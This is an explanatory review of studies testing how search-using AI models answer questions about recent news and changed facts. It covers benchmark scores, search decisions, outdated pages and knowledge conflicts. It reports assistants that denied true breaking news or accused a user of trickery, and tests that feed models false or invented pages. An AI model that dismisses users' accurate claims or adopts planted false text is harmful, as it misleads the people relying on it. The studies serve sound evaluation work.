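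In Braintrust's test, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 84.8% with You.com, an outside service, and 81.2% with OpenAI's search, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored about 79% with either You.com or Anthropic's search. Braintrust's page recommends You.com for questions about recent events, so its comparison calls for some caution. Braintrust gave every setup the same limit of five searches, which removes one possible cause of the large gaps that Zhang and colleagues found. Even so, switching services changed whether the answer was right on 186 questions for GPT and 198 for Claude, about one in seven for each model. Some of those changes would have happened without the switch, because a model's answers vary between runs and each setup answered each question only once.

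### Same-day news in six languages

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six models on news only hours old. Each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services. Local journalists write for each service, so the articles are not translations of one English original.

Each day, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions from each service's articles, in the article's language. Each question had five answer choices and asked for a specific detail, such as the host city of the latest peace talks between Ukraine and Russia. All six models answered at the same time, each using its maker's own search. The table shows the percentage of correct answers over the 14 days.

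| Model | English (US and Canada) | French (Africa) | Arabic | Hindi | Russian | Turkish | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97 | 95 | 98 | 90 | 98 | 96 | 96 |
| Grok 4 | 97 | 96 | 98 | 86 | 98 | 96 | 95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96 | 94 | 91 | 88 | 97 | 96 | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 | 91 | 91 | 82 | 91 | 93 | 90 |
| GPT-5 | 89 | 86 | 87 | 75 | 87 | 86 | 85 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74 | 72 | 71 | 55 | 68 | 74 | 69 |
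| All six | 91 | 89 | 89 | 79 | 90 | 90 | 88 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% on this multiple-choice test with Anthropic's search, compared with 40% on LiveNewsBench. Multiple choice is easier, and LiveNewsBench questions need several articles, but a gap this wide suggests the 40% partly reflects the setup Zhang and colleagues used.

Every model did worst in Hindi. Suzgun and colleagues attribute this mainly to search, since the models wrote Hindi fluently. When answering Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. For example, one BBC Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but models answered from English sources that put it at 10% to 12%. The test may have widened the gap because all the queries came from servers in the United States, where a search engine may favour English pages, and because BBC Hindi carried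 more local, transport and education stories, which models found harder in every language.

Suzgun and colleagues used three AI models to sort all 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 39% of cases the search had found nothing relevant enough, and in another 33% it had found a page on the same topic with different details. Only 3% came from misreading the right page. The sorting is approximate, since all three models agreed on just over half of the cases. It also does not show whether a search failed because of a poor query or a poor search engine.

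Some answers in the second group were marked wrong only because they differed from the BBC article. For example, the answer that 10% to 12% of merchant sailors are Indian has a source. The test measures whether a model can find a particular fact in a particular report, which is a stricter standard than whether its answer is defensible.

In another respect the test is generous, because a model can choose among five answers even when its search has found little. Without search, the models still answered 51% to 61% of the English questions correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. On one day in April, Suzgun and colleagues asked the same questions with and without the list of answers. Accuracy fell from 87% with the list to about 70% without it, although the strongest models lost only 11 to 13 percentage points. Most people type questions without a list of answers, so the lower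 figures better reflect ordinary use.

Accuracy fell much more when the question contained a mistake. For four days, Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in English questions and added a sixth option for insufficient information. One question asked about the six survivors of an avalanche at Lake Tahoe, and an option accurately described the nine victims. Four models that had scored 88% to 96% on the ordinary questions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones. GPT-5 accepted the false detail in 64% of cases. The 100 questions per model were deliberately misleading, so ordinary mistakes by users may lower accuracy less.

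### Which recent questions models answer reliably

Models are most reliable when a question names the thing that may have changed and the answer is a single, widely reported fact. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) asked eight models about people who had died or left public office between February and June 2026, after the models' training cutoffs. One question was whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died in March, was alive. They ran each model in their own harness and, where the maker offered one, in the maker's harness too. When the models were set to reason at length, accuracy on the questions about deaths was at least 96.5% in every combination of model and harness except one, which scored 86%.

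Accuracy is lower for facts that change while a story develops. In Braintrust's test, the four models with search correctly answered 88% of sports questions, 75% of disaster questions and 75% of politics questions. Sports reports usually state the score needed to answer a question, while casualty figures change from day to day and sources disagree. Questions that combined several facts or needed a calculation scored 13 points lower than questions about one fact. For these, the model must find each figure and also choose figures from the same date.

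A long answer also gives a model more chances to be wrong. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) gave four models access to web search and 3,135 prompts about politics, a third of them on current events. They split each response into separate claims, typically 11 to 19, and had an AI judge with web search check each one. The share of responses with no false claims was 91.1% for GPT-5.5, 75.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 58.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 57.1% for Grok 4.3. Fewer than one claim in 20 was false for every model, but one false claim was enough to exclude a response from these figures.

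Those response-level scores are probably too low. Human experts agreed only moderately on which claims were true, and the judge rejected some claims that the experts accepted. The judge also ran on OpenAI models, which may have favoured GPT-5.5, although Wilde and colleagues did not test this.

Answers in Phukan and colleagues' study were least reliable when the user did not mention the change. The researchers asked the same models for recommendations that a recent death or departure should have affected, such as veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword for a book. An answer that recommended Hoare was wrong. With long reasoning and in their makers' own harnesses, the models avoided recommending a dead person in 34.5% to 92% of cases. The typical model scored 27.5 points lower on these requests than on direct questions about the same people.

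The harness affected scores here too. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 34.5% in its maker's harness and 78% in the one that Phukan and colleagues built. The same switch lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score from 69% to 60%.

Phukan and colleagues deliberately chose difficult requests, keeping only those for which a model without search had recommended the person three times out of three. The failure rate on everyday requests is therefore likely to be much lower. The direct questions showed that the information was easy to find, but in more than half of the failures the model had never searched to check whether the person was still alive or in office.

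## Does a model know when to search and what to ask for?

A search tool helps only when the model uses it, so the model first has to judge whether it already knows the answer. This is hardest when the answer it learned has since changed, because it gives an outdated answer as readily as a current one.

In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's uncertainty indicates that the answer to a question changes over time. They took 400 questions, half with answers that stay the same and half with answers that change, and measured how unsure eleven models were of the words in their replies. Uncertainty was only weakly related to whether the answer changes, with correlations from 0.17 to 0.35, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

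### Two assistants that denied the news

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Shortly before 9 a.m. New York time, Wired asked several chatbots why this had happened, using the free versions that most people use. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and suggested that sensational headlines had confused the user. Perplexity, an AI search service that advertises real-time answers, also rejected the premise. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noted the same day, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, that Claude and Google's assistant did not make the mistake.

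Wired attributed the errors to old training data because that version of ChatGPT had a cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). It asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and ChatGPT searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is very unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. This explanation rests on one answer from each date, and there was more news coverage by the second. But two other assistants had answered correctly within hours of the raid, so coverage was already available online.

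Assistants don't search for every question because searching takes time and computing power. The companies don't disclose how their software decides when to search, but Perplexity's spokesman told Wired that the question had been flagged as "likely fraud" and so received fewer resources. The question's surprising premise may also have contributed to the problem. Suzgun and colleagues found that GPT-5 accepted false details in most of the questions they had altered, whereas here ChatGPT rejected a true one. When a premise contradicts a model's stored knowledge, the model has to search to find out whether the premise is wrong or new.

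### What prompts a model to search

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five commercial models on 400 multiple-choice questions. Half asked for textbook knowledge, such as which treaty regulates the arms trade. The other half asked about details in news reports from 17 and 18 November 2025, which, as far as the researchers knew, was after the models' cutoffs. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and on only 2 of the 200 textbook questions.

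Part of this apparent self-knowledge came from how the questions were worded. About 58% of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent", while only one textbook question did. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored each model by the share of news questions on which it searched and was right, minus the share on which it didn't search and had no sound answer. The two models scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a time word and 0.57 to 0.58 on the rest.

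Unlike GPT-5 mini, Mistral Small skipped the search on 152 of 191 news questions. On 90 of those it chose "not enough information", although a search could have supplied it. When it did search, it answered 38 of 39 questions correctly. Its instructions told it to search only for current information or for obscure facts it didn't know. A fault in the researchers' harness kept that instruction from reaching GPT-5 mini, which may explain some of the gap between the two models.

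GPT-4o was also more likely to search when the answer to a question changes. Pletenev and colleagues typed their 400 questions into its web interface and recorded when it searched. Its decisions had a correlation of 0.66 with linguists' labels for whether an answer changes, and 0.77 with a classifier's labels. No measure of uncertainty had a correlation above 0.36. Those measures came from other models, though, so GPT-4o's own uncertainty may have mattered more than this suggests.

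A request for a recommendation usually has no word like "current" or "latest" and doesn't look like a question about a changing fact. Phukan and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for a five-day itinerary in Normandy, and its plan included the Bayeux Tapestry Museum, which is closed until October 2027. When they asked about the museum by name, the same model found the closure and suggested alternatives.

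Longer reasoning makes a search more likely. With little reasoning, GPT-5.4 searched on 41.5% of the requests that a recent death should have affected, and it trailed the models with published weights by 34 points or more. With long reasoning, it searched on 97.5% and did better than every other model.

Even so, models often searched for the wrong thing. With long reasoning and in the researchers' own harness, every model except Claude Opus 4.7 searched on more than 92% of these requests, but they often looked for suitable candidates without checking whether the obvious one was alive. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and reasoning level, the model had not searched for the person's status in more than three quarters of its failures. Models did better with people who had left office. Phukan and colleagues suggest this is because officeholders change routinely, so models are more inclined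 to check.

### How old assumptions get into a query

A model writes its queries partly from the user's words and partly from its stored knowledge. Suppose someone asks whether the newest release of an accounting program can open old files. A model whose training data ends at version 11 may search for "version 11", although the company has since released version 13. The search engine will return good pages about version 11, and if they don't mention a newer release, the model will cite a real source for an answer about the wrong version.

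*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that more than half of models' search queries started from information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in any page it had fetched. After a failed search, models often reworded the same query. Relying on stored knowledge to write queries works well when the model half-knows the answer and uses the web to confirm it. On questions chosen to lie outside stored knowledge, scores with search were roughly 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, an older test of hard-to-find facts. Some of that drop may come from other differences between the two sets of questions.

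A model's assumption about the current year can affect almost any query about current events. *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes the model finding 2025 dates in some data and attributing them to a wrong clock on the user's computer. When the user asked what day it was, the model apologised and then placed April 2025 about a year in the future.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had access to Gemini 3 a day before its release in November 2025, and the model would not accept that the year was 2025 and accused him of trickery. Its pretraining data ended in 2024 and it had no internet connection at first, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. Once it could get live information, it accepted the date, apologised and described its condition as "a massive case of temporal shock", as quoted in BusinessGhana's *Gemini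 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

Karpathy's example comes from one conversation, but another user saw the same assumption in an ordinary task. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes asking the model to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. Google's summary of the model's reasoning showed that it treated the text as fiction set in 2025. A model making this assumption might also discount an accurate web page because of its date.

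### Does it help to state the date?

Stating the date in the model's instructions is the easiest remedy, and most commercial products already do it. This changes the year a model gives far more than the year implied by its verb tenses. Further experiments by van Adrichem and colleagues suggest why.

The current year a model states and the year implied by its verb tenses come from different stages of training. After pretraining alone, ten versions of a question about the current year produced answers scattered over many years. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer examples made the answers agree. When the researchers shifted every year in those examples by a fixed amount, the model's stated year moved with them. The year implied by verb tense had already formed during pretraining, from a vast number of sentences in the past and future tense. Fine-tuning on the shifted years moved it to the intended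 year in only one of eight models.

A model also has to learn to use the date line. When given the date in its instructions, a small model that had never seen such a line in fine-tuning stated the right year only 51% of the time, far less often than a copy that had seen them. Larger models can make fuller use of the date. With it in the instructions, the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.5 stated the right year every time, and its verb tenses matched that year for 53% of the years tested, the best result of any model.

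Van Adrichem and colleagues edited the weights directly and moved the verbs to within six years of the target in all eight cases, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. None of their methods moved both at once. They did not test search queries, so it is still an open question how much the older sense of the date affects what a model searches for.

### *Look It Up*: searching when memory cannot help

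Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, tested the decision to search, the query and the result together. The current version reports experiments from August 2026 on GPT-5 mini, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with its maker's own search tool. Kale did not tell the models to search and allowed them two searches per question.

The first set has 783 questions about facts with a fixed date before the models' cutoffs, such as who led an organisation in 2016. A model could in principle answer all of these from memory. The second has 288 questions whose answers changed after the cutoffs. Kale made them by rewriting questions from the first set in the present tense, for example changing "Who was the CEO of Company X in 2021?" to "Who is the current CEO of Company X?" The answers are short facts that a single good search should find.

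For comparison, Kale built a pipeline in which the model did not decide whether to search or what to search for. Software sent the question to Google, took the titles and extracts of the top two results, and had the same model summarise them and answer from the summary. The table shows the results on the 288 changed facts.

| Model | Questions on which it searched | Correct with its maker's search | Correct with the Google pipeline |
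|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.9% | 66.2% | 88.1% |

The models usually recognised that they needed to search, as expected, since most questions contain "current" or "currently". When they didn't search, they got every answer wrong. Based on the table, these missed searches account for about a fifth (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to two fifths (GPT-5 mini) of all wrong answers, so most errors came after the decision to search.

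The Google pipeline closely resembles the system Lazaridou and colleagues built in 2022, and it beat the newer tools by 19 to 25 points. It always searches, and it uses the question itself as the query, so the model cannot add an outdated assumption to it. This method suits the questions Kale chose, which already contained everything a good query needs. Lazaridou and colleagues found that a fixed query works less well on questions that need several steps. The pipeline also used a different search engine, so the gap doesn't measure the models' decisions alone.

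Two graduate students then examined samples of wrong answers the model gave after searching, and recorded the first thing that went wrong in each case.

| First thing to go wrong | Example | Share, fixed facts | Share, changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Asked who ran the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016, a model searched for "OKF CEO" and named a later head | 50–60% | 39–47% |
| Source | A search for Mozambique's president in 1996 led to a 1975 article about an earlier one | 23–40% | 40–53% |
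| Use of the evidence | A page listed Paris as the latest Summer Olympics host, but the model answered Tokyo | 11–17% | 7–16% |

The ranges cover the four models. GPT-5's three shares for changed facts add up to 107%, so the figures are approximate. Recording only the first error also raises the share for queries, because a bad query hides any later errors. Even so, models seldom failed after finding the right page, and Suzgun and colleagues found the same with same-day news. On changed facts, poor sources caused about as many failures as poor queries, probably because many older web pages give the previous answer.

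A second search did not usually make up for a failed first one. GPT-5 was right on 81% of the changed facts when it searched once and on 69% when it searched twice. A model is more likely to search again when the question is hard, so the lower accuracy doesn't mean that the second search did harm.

### Confidence becomes less informative with search on

On the 783 fixed facts, Kale also asked each model to state its confidence between 0 and 1. A model is *calibrated* if it is right about 70% of the time when it states 0.7, and so on along the scale. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is *expected calibration error*:

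ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The calculation sorts the N answers into groups by stated confidence. For each group b of n_b answers, it finds the absolute difference between the share that were correct and the average confidence. It then averages these differences, giving larger groups more weight. An error of 0.10 means stated confidence was off by 10 percentage points on average.

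| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search | Calibration error without search | Calibration error with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Search made every model more accurate, but made its confidence a worse guide to whether it was right. Kale attributes this to overconfidence, which cannot fully explain it. GPT-5 mini got 84.6% of the questions right with search, so complete certainty on every answer would have put its confidence only about 15 points too high, but the reported error was 27 points. The model must also have had low confidence in some correct answers, unless Kale calculated the error on a different set of answers.

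The table also shows that models don't always know facts from before their cutoff. Without search, they missed between a quarter and more than half of the questions about these facts. When they could search, they did so on roughly 77% to 87% of these questions, almost as often as on the changed facts. Pathirage and Srijomkwan's models hardly ever searched on textbook questions, but they could answer 99% of those from memory.

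### Searching every time, or only when in doubt

The success of the Google pipeline is an argument for searching every time. Kale recommends feeding live information to models through outside software instead of relying on their built-in search. But searching every time adds delay and cost, and search can make a model answer when it should decline.

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which had no proper answer (for example, how many eggs tigers lay). Giving the models a Wikipedia search tool raised their accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the other half, the share of questions they rightly declined to answer fell from about 54% to 48%. Most of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3 3B, which dropped from 61% to 28%. The other eight fell by about two and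 a half points on average, a small loss compared with the gain in accuracy.

Searching on every request does not solve the problem Phukan and colleagues found. A harness that always searches for the user's own words would look up "five-day itinerary in Normandy" and find travel guides written before the museum closed. The model has to notice that its plan depends on the museum being open, and then check whether it is.

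In another approach, the model first answers from memory and states its confidence, and the harness searches only if that confidence is below a threshold. Kale found that this balanced accuracy and cost well. Confidence was more reliable with search off, so it makes sense to ask for it before the model has access to the tool. But Kale measured confidence only on facts that had not changed. A threshold should trigger a search for things the model never learned, but it may miss facts that changed recently, because the model may still be very confident in the old answer.

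Pletenev and colleagues trained a small model to classify questions as *evergreen*, meaning that the answer never changes, or *mutable*. They had linguists label 4,757 questions in seven languages and trained the model on most of them. On the rest, it scored 0.906 on F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses and is 1 for a perfect classifier. GPT-4.1, given ten examples, scored 0.807. A harness could use such a classifier to require a search for every question it labels mutable, however confident the language model is.

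The classifier wrongly treated the area of Liechtenstein as changeable and the number of books Stephen King has written as fixed. It made the first kind of mistake twice as often, but a needless search usually does less harm than an outdated answer. It could not have classified some questions from their wording alone. For example, the number of books by an author can grow during the author's life and is mostly settled after death, so the right label can depend on whether the author has died since the classifier was trained.

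## Why do models still answer wrongly after finding the right page?

Sometimes a search returns the right page but the model never opens it. In other cases the model reads the page, but the page contradicts the model's stored knowledge or another fetched page. Researchers call such a contradiction a *knowledge conflict*. A fact that has changed often causes both kinds, because the model learned the old answer in training and many pages online still give it.

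### Pages that models find but don't open

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested models on 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff any of the models' developers had reported. In August they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, whether it was accurate that "Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal". Luna searched PayPal's website for Chriss's name, received 18 results and opened none of them. It answered yes and cited an old article on the company's site, although Enrique Lores had been chief executive since 1 March.

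With OpenAI's own search, Luna answered from the short extracts in the result list, without opening a page, 54% of the time. To compare models on equal terms, Walters and colleagues also gave seven model setups the same ten saved results for each fact, always including the correct page. Answers based on extracts alone were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened and cited a page. Some of that gap probably reflects differences between the models that skipped pages and those that opened them, since Qwen3 8B, the smallest model, answered from extracts 76% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B did so less than 3% of the time.

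A more direct test used 50 claims about footballers and basketball players who had changed clubs in 2026. Each claim named the old club, so the right response was to reject it. When Google's Gemma 4 31B had to find the player's page in the search results, it accepted 14 of the 50 claims, all without opening any page. When the researchers put the player's Wikipedia page into the prompt, it accepted none. GPT-OSS-20B accepted 11 of 47 claims when it had to find the page and 1 of 50 when the page was in the prompt.

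The extracts were a poor substitute for the pages because they often disagreed with each other. In the sports facts, they gave the current club for 72% of players and the former club for 70%. A harness could require the model to open at least one page before answering, which would use a few thousand tokens. Some errors would remain, since Qwen3 8B accepted 8 of 49 outdated claims even with the right page in its prompt.

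### Fetched text against stored knowledge

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) measured how often a model replaces its own answer with one it has just read, using 3,629 questions about dated news events. Of these, 1,827 concern events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the training cutoffs of the five models tested on them. The other 1,802 concern events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs of all six models in the study.

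Each model first answered without any text, which showed what it already knew. Accuracy ranged from 41% (DeepSeek-V3) to 78% (GPT-5.1) on the earlier events, but only from 1% to 10% on the later ones. Each model then answered again after reading one short passage in the style of a news report. Gemini 3 Flash wrote three versions of the passage, one supporting the right answer, one supporting a specific wrong answer, and one without the answer.

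The prompts also handled conflicts between the passage and the model's own knowledge differently. The *Baseline* prompt told the model to use both, and to give the answer it believed correct if they disagreed. The *Verify* prompt told it to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then either answer mainly from the passage or decline. The table shows how often models gave the wrong answer that the false passage supported.

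| Model | Earlier events, Baseline | Earlier events, Verify | Later events, Baseline | Later events, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 80.5% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 93.4% | 89.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 88.8% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | not tested | 71.6% | 60.9% |

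For questions about later events, the models had almost nothing to check the passage against and usually accepted it. When the passage was true, the same models answered 72% to 87% of these questions correctly under the Baseline prompt. A model that rejected unfamiliar claims would resist false passages better, but it could not use search to answer questions about new events.

For earlier events, stored knowledge gave models only some protection against false passages. Under the Baseline prompt, GPT-5.1 still followed the false passage on 33% of the questions it had answered correctly without any text. The figure for DeepSeek-V3 was 63%.

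Models did worse on earlier events under the Verify prompt, which asked them to check the passage but also to answer from it. When asked whom Joe Biden had picked as health secretary in December 2020, o4-mini correctly named Xavier Becerra, both without a passage and under the Baseline prompt with a false one. Under Verify, it gave the passage's false answer, Julian Castro. Lai and Huang attribute this mainly to the instruction to answer from the passage. On a set of 902 later events, giving passages priority without asking for a check made models follow false ones 2 to 15 percentage points more often than under Baseline. Adding the check lowered that rate in all five models tested, but it also led models to decline to answer when the passage was true. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages about earlier events fell from 92% to 63%.

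Another prompt warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the model to trust its own knowledge over it. On earlier events, this reduced how often GPT-5.1 abandoned answers it knew, from 33% to 13%, and accuracy with true passages changed by less than a percentage point in every model. This is a good result for facts that don't change, but the instruction is risky for facts that changed after training, because the stored answer is wrong. A model told to trust its memory might reject the page announcing PayPal's new chief executive. The experiment hardly tests this case, because models had no old answer for most of the later events.

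The opposite mistake is also common. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) describes tests in which the model already knew the current answer but was given a document with an outdated one. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without any document, but a single outdated document changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. On software questions, the models tested abandoned a smaller share of their correct answers, between 17% and 35%.

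In both studies the model received a single text, and in Lai and Huang's that text had no source or date. A real search returns several pages, which a model can compare. The results are therefore better evidence of how readily models accept text than of how often search users get wrong answers.

### What happens inside a model that ignores the page

Walters and colleagues also looked for the point in a model's processing where the old answer prevails over the new one. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can convert the model's internal state after each layer into a rough ranking of possible next words. Walters and colleagues gave three models a short list of facts about a player, including his old club, which for Anthony Gordon was Newcastle United. They then supplied his current Wikipedia page, which named Barcelona, and tracked how each club's rank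 changed from layer to layer.

When Qwen3 8B answered correctly, the new club's score rose above the old club's in the upper layers and stayed there. When it answered wrongly, the new club often scored higher at first, but the old club overtook it in the final layers. The same reversal occurred in GPT-OSS-20B, but when Gemma 4 31B answered wrongly, the old club scored higher throughout. In all three models, the page raised the new club's score even when the model answered wrongly, though by less than when it answered correctly. The page also lowered the old club's score far less when the model answered wrongly, and in Gemma 4 31B it did not lower it at all.

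The measurement doesn't show what caused the reversal, and the old club was in the prompt as well as in the model's training. The same can happen in ordinary use when a user's question contains an outdated assumption.

### Outdated pages next to current ones

A model with a real search tool more often has to choose between conflicting pages. In *HOH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied the simplest such conflict, in which one page is an older version of the other. Their software compared monthly copies of Wikipedia, found sentences whose facts had changed, and had a language model write a question about each change. For example, the article on the basketball player Russell Westbrook changed his team from the Los Angeles Clippers to the Denver Nuggets between the July and August 2024 copies. The tests used 10,000 of the 96,124 questions.

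The researchers gave each model today's date and the date of every passage, and told it to prefer the most current information. They then compared an outdated passage with one on a similar subject that did not contain the answer.

| Passages supplied | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current passage and one on a similar subject | 93% correct | 90% | 80% |
| The current passage and an outdated one | 83% | 68% | 56% |

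Adding more passages on similar subjects did little harm. Llama 3.1 70B still answered 93% of questions correctly with six of them. Passages that offered a plausible but wrong answer did more harm. When a search found only the outdated passage, models often gave its answer confidently, but with no useful passage they tended to say they did not know.

The order of the passages also mattered, but its effect differed between models. When given only the current and outdated passages, Llama 3.1 70B was right 90% of the time with the newest first and 75% with the newest last. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 42% with the newest first and 70% with the newest last. Sorting search results by date may therefore help one model and harm another.

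Ranking recent pages higher keeps some outdated pages out of the top results, but it also keeps out some current ones. Ouyang and colleagues found that it cut the chance of an outdated page appearing in the top five from 88% to 50%, and the chance of a current page appearing there from 87% to 70%. A page's age is an unreliable sign of whether it is out of date, because an article from 2019 can still be the best source for a fact that hasn't changed since.

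These were small or older models, and the outdated passages were earlier versions of the same article, so the date was almost the only way to tell which version was current. Newer models seem to handle old pages better, judging by the tests in the next two sections.

### TREK: rerunning the model on the correct evidence

Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, built a set of tests called TREK to find which step of a search causes a wrong answer. They took 144 English questions about fast-changing facts from three existing benchmarks: 49 multi-step questions from FreshQA, 31 questions from InfoDeepSeek, and 64 from SealQA, a 2025 benchmark whose expert authors revised each question until leading models consistently failed it.

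| Model, set to reason at length | Closed-book | With search | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% | 30.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% | 22.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7% | 40.3% | 23.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3% | 17.4% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.8% | 16.0% | 4.2 |

Search helped every model in the table, but it helped Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 8B much less. SealQA was the hardest part for the three models at the top of the table. Search raised GPT-5.4's score there from 29.7% to 54.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 56.2%. The closed-book scores are fairly high, probably because newer models learned many of the answers in training, as with FreshQA as a whole.

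Hu and colleagues then looked for the cause of each wrong answer. Each question came with the addresses of pages known to contain the answer, and they had recorded every query and every address the search returned. An automated procedure first checked whether the search had found the evidence, either on those pages or on others with the same facts. If it had not, a language model judged whether the queries were reasonable. The error counted as a retrieval failure if they were, and as a query failure if they were not.

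The procedure separately tests how well the model uses evidence. It first reruns the model on the correct pages alone. If the answer is still wrong, the model misinterpreted the evidence, for instance by misreading a table. If the answer is right, the procedure reruns the model on the correct pages plus everything the original search returned. If the answer is then wrong, the other pages distracted the model.

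Suppose someone asks a model who has won the Grammy for Album of the Year most often. Engineers and mixers also receive the award, and the engineers Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea were tied at four wins each until Ghenea won a fifth in February 2024. The model searches, finds a page with the new record and an older page with the tie, and answers that the two men share the record. Given only the new page, it names Ghenea. Given both pages again, it repeats the tie. This shows that the older page distracted the model, since the search had found the correct page and the model could read it.

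Hu and colleagues first excluded wrong answers caused by errors in the answer key or the grading. Of GPT-5.4's remaining wrong answers, 88.9% involved a failure to use evidence and 27.8% a query or retrieval failure. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. The shares add up to more than 100% because one wrong answer can involve both kinds of failure. Distraction was the main problem, and interpretation errors became more common on harder questions.

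Two human reviewers agreed closely with the automated diagnoses, but the number of cases is small. The percentages and the published significance tests imply 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search had found the needed evidence in 13 of the 18 and 20 of the 26. GPT-5.4 had 43 answers marked wrong and Gemini had 51, so many of the others were probably marked wrong because of errors in the answer key. About three quarters of the key's errors were out-of-date answers. The models' real accuracy is probably higher than the table suggests.

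### Distractors that are newer than the right answer

To study distraction under fixed conditions, Hu and colleagues assembled a set of documents for each of the 144 questions and switched off live search. They had found that in earlier tests of this kind, including Ouyang and colleagues' and a version of SealQA that supplies documents, almost all the distractors were older than the correct page, so a model could pass by choosing the newest document. The new test adds kinds of distractor that this strategy doesn't work on. The Grammy question illustrates all of these new kinds.

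| Kind of distractor | Example | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated | A page from before February 2024 on which Coyne and Ghenea are tied with four wins | Ghenea has since won again |
| Answers a different question | A 2026 page on which Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists | The question includes engineers and mixers |
| Old page with a new date | The same tie, on a page dated 2026 | Someone has changed only the date |
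| Invented | A 2026 page on which the engineer John Hanes has six wins | The claim is false |

The outdated pages and the pages answering a different question came from the real web. The researchers made the other two kinds and gave them invented addresses such as "totally-real-news.info". Each question had up to 20 distractors, and its documents totaled 40,000 to 65,000 tokens on average.

| Documents supplied | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
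|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pages only | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| With outdated pages and pages answering a different question | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| With all four kinds, web addresses shown | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
| With all four kinds, web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

Outdated pages alone lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score by about six points, and the hardest mix lowered it by almost 37. Document length does not explain the difference, since it was similar in each mix. In a separate check on the SealQA questions, the model scored about the same with 5 outdated distractors as with 20, and whether the correct page came first, in the middle or last.

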